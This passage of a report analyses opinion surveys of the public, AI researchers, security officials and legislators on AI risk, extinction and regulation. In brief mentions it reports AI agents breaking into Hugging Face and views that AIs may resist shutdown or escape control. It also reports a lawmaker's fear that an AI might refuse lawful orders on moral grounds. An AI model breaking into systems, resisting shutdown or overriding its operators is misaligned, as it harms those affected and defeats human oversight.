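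Whether a poll offers a middle answer matters nearly as much. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 27 February to 3 March 2026, 57 per cent thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34 per cent thought the reverse. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent chose, while 39 per cent saw more harm and only 9 per cent saw more good. The polls differ in other ways too, but most people who give the optimistic answer to a two-way question seem to be only mildly optimistic. The pessimists are firmer. In the Ipsos poll, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good.

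Offering a "not sure" option seems to affect only some answers. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press reported in October 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Pew offered a "not sure" option in February, and roughly a fifth of respondents chose it. About two-thirds still said "too fast", but only 2 per cent said "too slow". Concern about speed is thus one of the more consistent findings across pollsters.

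People agree much less about what to do. Quinnipiac found that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States needed it to compete and needed to develop it faster than China. A headline that "Americans want to stop AI" could refer to either a pause until a safety check or a permanent end.

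### Users, the young and the parties

Americans have not become more accepting of AI as they have used it more, although Gallup's 2025 report suggested that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow". By February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and the share who had used ChatGPT had risen from 34 to 44 per cent in a year. In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, while more people described themselves as knowledgeable about it.

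Users are still more positive about AI than non-users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a survey of 1,320 adults, conducted from 16 June to 19 July, on whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive, negative, or equally positive and negative. Among heavy users, 29 per cent expected a positive impact and 29 per cent a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, the figures were 9 per cent and 54 per cent. The simplest explanation that fits the national trend is that people who already like AI choose to use it more. If so, sceptics whose employers require them to start using a chatbot may well remain sceptical.

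Young adults use AI more than any other age group and like it least. Pew found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, and that those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm them and society. In the Bentley–Gallup surveys, the share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent. Worry about jobs may explain part of the growing pessimism, since young people are looking for their first jobs. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about every other aspect of AI, though the general pessimism could just as easily have come first.

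The effect of party is weaker and less settled. In the Ipsos poll, 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But in a Fox News poll in March, Republicans were among the groups most concerned about AI taking control of humans, at 58 per cent, and very conservative voters were more concerned still, at 63 per cent. Republicans may have become calmer after President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, took a side. Conservatives may also be more bothered by the idea of being controlled by a machine than by extinction. Testing these explanations would require asking the same question on both dates.

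Some of the partisan difference is probably about who is in power. Pew asked people in 2024 and again in 2026 whether they were confident that the government could regulate AI effectively. Between the two surveys, Trump returned to the White House, and the share of Republicans who lacked confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74 per cent. A change in the government's ability to regulate AI would not explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Large minorities in each party disagree with the majority, which fits CBS News's conclusion that views of AI did not closely follow age or party.

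### Groups in the answers

Few of these questions distinguish between the five views, but some answers give a rough idea of how common a view is. In the Fox News poll, 12 per cent thought AI would change life not much or not at all in the next few years, so at most about that many hold the strict Tool view. The clearest accelerationists are the 2 to 8 per cent who think AI is developing too slowly. Polls have rarely asked whether AI's effects will take decades, so the size of the normal-technology camp is unknown, though 53 per cent of voters in the Fox News poll expected life to change "a lot" within a few years.

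Latent class analysis instead infers hidden groups from people's answers. Suppose 60 per cent of the population belongs to a worried group and 40 per cent to a relaxed group. Each worried person has an 80 per cent chance of being very concerned about jobs and the same chance of being very concerned about privacy. For each relaxed person, both chances are 20 per cent. The method assumes that the two answers are independent within each group, so the chances multiply. Worried people with both concerns make up 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384 of the population, and relaxed people with both concerns make up 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016. Someone with both concerns therefore has a 0.384 / 0.400, or 96 per cent, chance of being in the worried group. In a real survey, the computer also has to estimate the group sizes and the chances.

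Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied this to 5,255 Americans whom Pew had surveyed from 12 to 18 August 2024. They used nine questions. Six were about concern over bias, impersonation, misuse of personal data, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. The others were about excitement, trust and regulation. They found four classes:

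| Class | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned on all six; most distrust AI with important decisions and want more regulation |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | The highest levels of concern |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned on all six; divided on trust and regulation |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Often little or no concern; the most excited and most trusting class |

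The class names can mislead. People in the "Extreme Alarm" class may be thinking mainly of scams and lost jobs, since none of the nine questions mentioned extinction or superintelligence. The "ambivalent" class is the friendliest to AI. The classes differ mostly in how concerned people are, so the analysis comes close to placing people on a single scale from little concern to a great deal.

The number of classes was also partly a judgement. Rafe and colleagues tried one to seven classes, and the usual measure of fit, which balances accuracy against complexity, kept improving up to seven. They chose four because the improvement became much smaller after that and a fifth class would have contained only 1.5 per cent of the sample.

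In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), the Swedish researchers Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked about expectations instead of concerns and found quite different groups. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in 2024, and 1,026 took part. Each said yes or no to a list of developments. Major medical breakthroughs were expected by 82.6 per cent, a major increase in unemployment by 40.9 per cent, and superintelligent machines beyond human control by 33.9 per cent.

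Of the Swedish respondents, 46.7 per cent were optimists, who mostly expected medical advances, better living standards and few harms. Another 11.2 per cent were sceptics, who expected little benefit or harm from AI, and none of them expected it to raise living standards. The remaining 42.2 per cent were ambivalents, whose mix of views matches no manifesto. In this group, 81 per cent expected medical breakthroughs, 70 per cent mass unemployment and 65 per cent uncontrollable superintelligence. MIRI's researchers might accept all of that as a description of the years before a catastrophe, but they would not expect so many Swedes to give these answers.

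Fewer respondents expected machines that could do every type of job as well as humans (28.4 per cent) than expected uncontrollable superintelligence. These answers may be partly consistent, since a machine could outwit people without being able to lay bricks. But they also suggest that, unlike most writers on the subject, many respondents do not see superintelligence as the next step after human-level AI. The odds of being an optimist rather than a sceptic were 2.56 times as high for people with higher education.

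The contrast between Sweden and the United States probably reflects the survey questions as much as the countries themselves, because six questions about how worried people are will not identify a large group of enthusiasts.

### Other countries

Gallup reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in Western countries. American figures are therefore a poor guide to opinion worldwide.

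Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared policy preferences in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people, at least 2,000 in each country. When polls ask about AI laws, people can usually support them without giving anything up, so the researchers used a conjoint experiment. Each person saw pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how each feature affected people's choices.

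Safety mattered most in people's choices. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This preference was clear but not overwhelming, and it was about four times as large as the preference for government over company control or the preference for international over national rules.

A single measure of worry would miss some of the differences between countries. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The preference for safety was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072). Many Chinese respondents apparently want the state to regulate AI without wanting it to slow AI down. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves. International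 rules were popular in five countries, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

Whether people leaned left or right made no difference to these choices, but those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or consequential for their own lives preferred safety more strongly. People with high incomes, higher education and managerial or professional jobs, the group most officials come from, cared less than others about putting safety first.

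### Worry without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of other voters who named AI as a top issue. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were about as likely as others to treat AI as a priority.

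Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. Alternatively, some respondents may use "likely" loosely, and others may think no politician can do anything about the danger. The poll came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in August, so the 6 per cent figure may be out of date.

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents rated the goals rather than ranking them, so they could call everything important, and they rated most goals highly. An official deciding whether to act on such a figure has to guess how many votes depend on it.

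Voters have not attached the issue to a party either. Ipsos asked which party people trusted more on thirteen issues, and AI had the largest share answering "neither", at 49 per cent, ahead of corruption at 41. On AI, 26 per cent chose the Democrats and 19 per cent the Republicans. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51 per cent said the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans, leaving only 3 per cent for any other answer. Taken alone, the Fox figures would suggest a country divided along party lines and would miss the large share of people who trust neither party on AI.

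Public opinion can shift quickly when AI becomes a local issue. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July 2026. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly changed, moving from 42 to 39 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

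## Do AI researchers see AI as an existential threat?

AI researchers understand the technology far better than most people who answer opinion polls, but the results of surveys of researchers vary just as widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 77 per cent of AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 3 per cent of researchers prioritise existential risks. Both figures can be right because the two surveys used very different questions.

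### What the 3 per cent measures

O'Donovan's team at University College London surveyed a random sample of people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. The team invited 99,516 people and had 4,260 usable responses when the survey closed on 22 July 2024, about 4 per cent of the number invited. The team's reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey.

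One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people typed an answer. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer, and put 3.4 per cent under existential risk, meaning extinction or something like it. Because people were asked for only one worry, this figure leaves out anyone who thought extinction quite possible but worried more about jobs.

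The figure also depends on how the coders divided the answers into categories. They put 4.0 per cent of answers under "alignment and control", 2.0 per cent under "advanced AI", 1.6 per cent under unspecified "safety" and 1.0 per cent under "disempowerment". With existential risk, these add up to 12 per cent if no answer had more than one of the five labels, which would be more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6 per cent. But other categories can be combined too. Nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so researchers do seem to have thought first of what people do with AI.

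In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder, Karanam, admits that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", still goes too far, because nobody asked the respondents whether they were concerned about extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Some of their results fit this. Eighty-seven per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. But 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, although respondents decided for themselves what AGI meant. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent about hype, compared with 1 per cent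 and 10 per cent of those who didn't.

### What the 5 per cent measures

The best-known figure on the other side comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and was published in final form two years later. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI venues, paid respondents $50 each, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15 per cent took part. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about the probability of disaster. The median answer was 5 per cent for two of the questions and 10 per cent for the third.

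The table compares these questions with others that researchers have answered. The poll of computational linguists is an earlier one that Grace and colleagues cite.

| Survey | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | Write down the one thing about AI that worries them most | 3.4% wrote about existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Say how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves | 86% said AI spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern |
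| Same survey | Give the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%; 47% gave at least 10% |
| Same survey | Give the probability that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI | Median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
| Same survey | Give the probability that AI advances cause it within 100 years | Median 5%; 41% gave at least 10% |
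| Computational linguists, 2022 | Agree or disagree that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| Field, published 2025 | Agree or disagree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

A researcher could think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI ends or permanently disempowers humanity, but worry most about fake videos at election time. She would give the median answer to Grace's first question, probably agree with Field's statement, and be among the 97 per cent in the London survey.

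About half of the AI researchers in Grace's survey rated 11 AI scenarios. Their biggest worries were false information, manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control, dangerous groups making weapons, and inequality. A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh for extreme concern. In the full sample, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of that group gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5 per cent chance. These answers are consistent, since researchers can give disaster a 5 per cent chance and worry more about other harms they think are far more likely.

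The probabilities are rough, though. The median was 10 per cent for extinction caused by losing control of AI, but only 5 per cent for extinction caused by AI advances in general, which should include loss of control. The medians exaggerate the difference. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as slightly more than half of them say 10 or above. For loss of control, 51 per cent of respondents did so, compared with 47 per cent for AI advances in general. Chance could explain a gap of that size between two random groups.

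A more serious doubt is whether people mean 5 per cent when they write it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, Grace replies that a researcher who meant a tiny fraction of a per cent would have written 0 or 1, and that many people gave answers well above 5. This is a reasonable reply for researchers used to numbers, but nobody seems to have tried the "1 in X" format on them.

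It is also unclear what disaster the respondents had in mind. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the survey were variations on a 5 per cent chance that AI could "wipe out humanity". But the question also covered permanent disempowerment, and Grace accepts that literal extinction may account for a small share of the 5 per cent.

### Do the sceptics know less?

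Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, puts P(doom) at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun puts it at practically zero. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, plus about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that also funded the study. Of the 111 people who responded, about 9 per cent, or at most ten people, were safety researchers.

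Field's respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two groups. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group wanted AGI sooner than the second.

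Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints, but the analysis groups statements that go together, and many people may agree with some from each set. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. That is a sensible position, just as a civil engineer can think engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing without expecting many to collapse. The 77 per cent is therefore weak evidence of alarm.

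Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", MIRI's point that almost any goal gives an AI reason to avoid being switched off, or had only heard the name. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing this research than from disagreeing with it.

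Fear of AI could just as well lead people to learn the vocabulary of AI safety as the other way round, since people who already fear AI read about it and some make it their job. If so, teaching skeptics the terms might change few minds. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Unfamiliarity with the terms also doesn't explain why LeCun, who has debated AI risk in public for years, disagrees with Yampolskiy.

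A better test is to teach people something and see whether they change their minds. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant change in views. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 20 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments to be persuaded.

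Grace and colleagues have a larger sample but the same difficulty. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9 per cent among people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5 per cent among those who had thought little. In another comparison, 71 per cent of the first group and 34 per cent of the second gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. The 71 per cent figure can't be right if, as the paper reports elsewhere, both groups had a median of 5 per cent on the same question. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are worried.

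Self-selection can have very large effects on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before an event at Harvard, using a version of Grace's first question. Their average estimate was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among the researchers in Grace's survey. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the main reason for the gap is surely that the audience had chosen to attend.

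Self-selection probably didn't produce the 5 per cent median in Grace's survey, since respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same figure. Their answers also count against Field's theory that ignorance makes researchers dismiss the danger. If that were so, those who had thought least about it should have given answers close to zero.

### The newest panels

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if AI by then can match or beat the best humans at mental and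 physical tasks.

These figures can't simply replace Grace's because they cover different outcomes. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would count here but fall far short of extinction, while a permanent loss of control in which nobody died would count toward Grace's figures but not these. The panel's answers show that much of the disagreement about danger is about how fast AI will progress, since the same experts rate the danger five times as high when they assume rapid progress.

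Experts also think an AI-driven disaster is more likely than the public does, but they are more hopeful about AI overall. They gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the public gave 35 per cent. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

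Nobody can yet check forecasts of extinction, and short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term estimate to trust. In a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, according to Grace and colleagues. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with the tournament's experts, who came from several fields, on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and found that the two groups did about equally well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a much gloomier group, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance, and found that their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate.

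### How old the answers are

Both of the large surveys of researchers are out of date. Grace's respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the London team's survey closed before OpenAI released its first "thinking" model. In 2023 Grace's respondents did not expect AI to have an even chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until after 2047. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Alpöge and Claude found a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. The proof doesn't quite meet Grace's milestone, which required AI to work without more input from humans, because Alpöge guided the approach.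 The panel's question also counted substantial help, which Claude gave.

Even the 2026 forecasts were soon out of date. In the spring, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

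Researchers' fears have not necessarily grown as they have come to expect advanced AI sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which Grace's respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the median stayed at 5 per cent. Grace said in October 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey would appear soon. The institute's latest questions about catastrophe closed on 10 June 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

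## What do officials and legislators believe about AI?

Officials and legislators, unlike the AI researchers who fear extinction, can pass laws about AI, but there is much less evidence about what they believe. They are hard to reach, and the studies that have reached them are mostly small and American, and some predate ChatGPT.

### A survey of national security practitioners

The fullest evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 people more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven per cent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and the group included retired generals and former under secretaries.

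IST invited 350 people, whom it found through professional networks and other respondents' suggestions, so the sample leans towards people who already think about AI. Of the sample, 85 per cent dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey and partnered on the project. The institute also published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but a survey with such a partner may appeal most to people who share its worries. The foreword suggests that the sample's size kept it from leaning too far either way, but another hundred people from the same networks would probably lean the same way.

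IST asked these specialists for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 per cent. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, a claim the median does not support.

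It is also unclear whether respondents imagined a brief loss of control or a permanent one. Their other answers suggest that most, unlike MIRI's researchers, expect people to survive it. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next 50 years below 1 per cent, and only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also seem less worried about extinction than the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, although Grace's question was broader and had no 50-year limit.

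The survey's most quoted result is that 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. IST asked how large a risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five per cent said less than 1 per cent, 26 per cent said 5 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit. Only 56 people gave definite answers both to this question and to the one about catastrophe before 2050, so the 61 per cent is 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, and they may not all think the risk is too high. Somebody who chose "1 to 5 per cent" twice might put the risk at 2 per cent and accept 4. The other 25 put the risk in a higher range than the one they would accept. They are 45 per cent of the 56, a large share for people who help to make security policy.

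Respondents' median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032. They expected superintelligence about five years later, although twenty thought it would never arrive.

### Support for limits, doubts about institutions

Thinking the risk too high did not lead many practitioners to demand a halt. On the trade-off between developing AI quickly and developing it safely, 38 per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Only 12 per cent wanted to prioritise safety strongly. They agreed much more about particular uses:

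- Ninety-six per cent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Fifty-six per cent wanted to rule out lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation.
- Fifty-two per cent wanted to rule out AI in mass surveillance.
- Sixty-one per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed.

IST also asked which kind of AI developers should prioritise. Only 10 per cent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind the leading companies are trying hardest to build.

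The same people doubted that anyone could enforce such limits. Although most favoured arms control, they rated international coordination the least effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe, well behind testing and technical safeguards. The gaps in American defences they named most often were slow responses (59 per cent) and weak laws and regulations (48 per cent). In written comments, some said that the government cannot test AI systems itself and has to rely on what vendors tell it, and that no procedure exists for acting on a warning sign. None of the 42 people who answered a section on cybersecurity was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI that went beyond its task.

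Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as broad support for guardrails alongside "low confidence that institutions are prepared to deliver them". Their descriptive analysis shows this pattern for the group as a whole, but not whether the individuals who most want guardrails also trust institutions least. An official who holds both views might ask for money to build a testing agency, or might decide that a rule nobody can enforce is not worth passing.

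Some respondents thought their colleagues held something like the Tool view. One complained that the community treats AI "as a tool to acquire" when it is changing the conditions in which states deter each other and make decisions. Others thought talk of AGI mostly helped companies attract investment. The survey closed before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it cannot show whether the news changed anyone's mind.

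### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Earlier surveys of elected officials recorded one such change. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, although the difference between those two increases was not statistically significant.

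The officials also became more pessimistic about the long term. In 2022, 37 per cent expected AI's overall impact by 2100 to be positive and 35 per cent expected it to be negative. A year later, 22 per cent expected a positive impact and 55 per cent a negative one. Their support for particular policies and their expectations about particular effects by 2050, such as those on jobs, surveillance or democracy, did not change significantly. If they had learned something new from ChatGPT about what AI would do, those answers should have changed too. It seems more likely that the publicity made AI feel like a matter for government, which is closer to agenda-setting than to persuasion. Different people answered the two survey waves, so part of the shift may also come from who chose to respond.

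Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's effects but differed on most policies. For instance, Democrats were more likely to favour bias audits of hiring software and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Only about 30 per cent of all the officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI. No question about effects covered extinction or loss of control, though one covered war between great powers.

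### How AI becomes a partisan issue

State legislators showed the same pattern even earlier. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 of them in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. The response rate was only about 2 per cent, so those who replied probably had some interest in the subject. Republicans were over-represented.

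Seventy-six per cent of the Democrats and 70 per cent of the Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67 per cent of the Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of the Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. They differed on particular uses of AI mainly where the parties already disagreed about the underlying subject. The table gives the share in each party who thought the risks of a use outweighed its benefits.

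| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Automation of labour | 30% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

Jacobson and colleagues then followed four state laws through hearings and votes, and identified four things that can turn AI into a partisan issue.

The first is how a bill's supporters define the problem. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents, including a defence lawyers' association, called racial bias in these tools a theoretical problem. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued instead that nobody should be judged by a "black box". The legislature unanimously passed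 the new version, which opened the tools to public inspection.

Legislators' support also depends on the policy tool. Both parties in Illinois supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. It carried no penalties, but some Republicans voted against it.

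Two Colorado laws illustrate how witnesses and policy area affect votes on AI bills. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, a bill pausing police and school purchases of facial recognition had six academics in favour and only two witnesses against, and some Republicans voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues think that including schools helped keep the bill out of the usual partisan argument about policing. They call this "subsystem shopping", in which a bill's supporters choose the policy area where it will meet the least resistance.

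This is a plausible account, but four laws are too few to separate the possible causes. The Colorado bills differed in their witnesses, their subject and whether they restricted companies or public bodies, and any of these differences could explain the votes. All four bills passed, so the study cannot show how often partisanship defeats a bill. In Idaho, commercial interest may have mattered more than wording. A trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail, helped draft the bill.

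More recent evidence suggests that party now matters more. According to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, based on a database of members' public statements and bills, views in Congress largely follow party lines. Democrats generally want more guardrails, and most Republicans favour a hands-off approach. In an anonymous poll of 40 Ohio legislators in March 2026, reported in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), the parties differed over who should regulate AI. Seventy-three per cent of Democrats chose the federal government, while 40 per cent of Republicans chose the states, 28 per cent chose the federal government and others were undecided. Few in either party were alarmed. Most of the 40 used AI in their work, and only 10 per cent saw it primarily as a threat to jobs. The percentages are consistent with a group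 of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so two or three different answers would have changed them noticeably.

Party is a much weaker predictor of how powerful a member of Congress expects AI to become. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, used Claude to score members' statements and counted roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously. According to the podcast version on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), these members showed no obvious party split, though views on existential risk divided by party at the extremes. Most members who discussed AI mentioned China. Claude found no substantial statement from 151 members. The post and the NOTUS database cover only public statements, so both would miss private worries.

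Members' worries about AI at a House roundtable in April 2026 were more varied than their party labels suggest. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a Democrat who feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots and a Republican who feared that an AI system might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces take lethal action. The Republican's fear was also about losing control of AI, but to a system that was too scrupulous. The parties are also divided internally. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, had ordered a one-year pause on data centres, while a progressive state senator who had wanted a three-year pause was touring the state to press for more.

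### The risks that state committees wrote down

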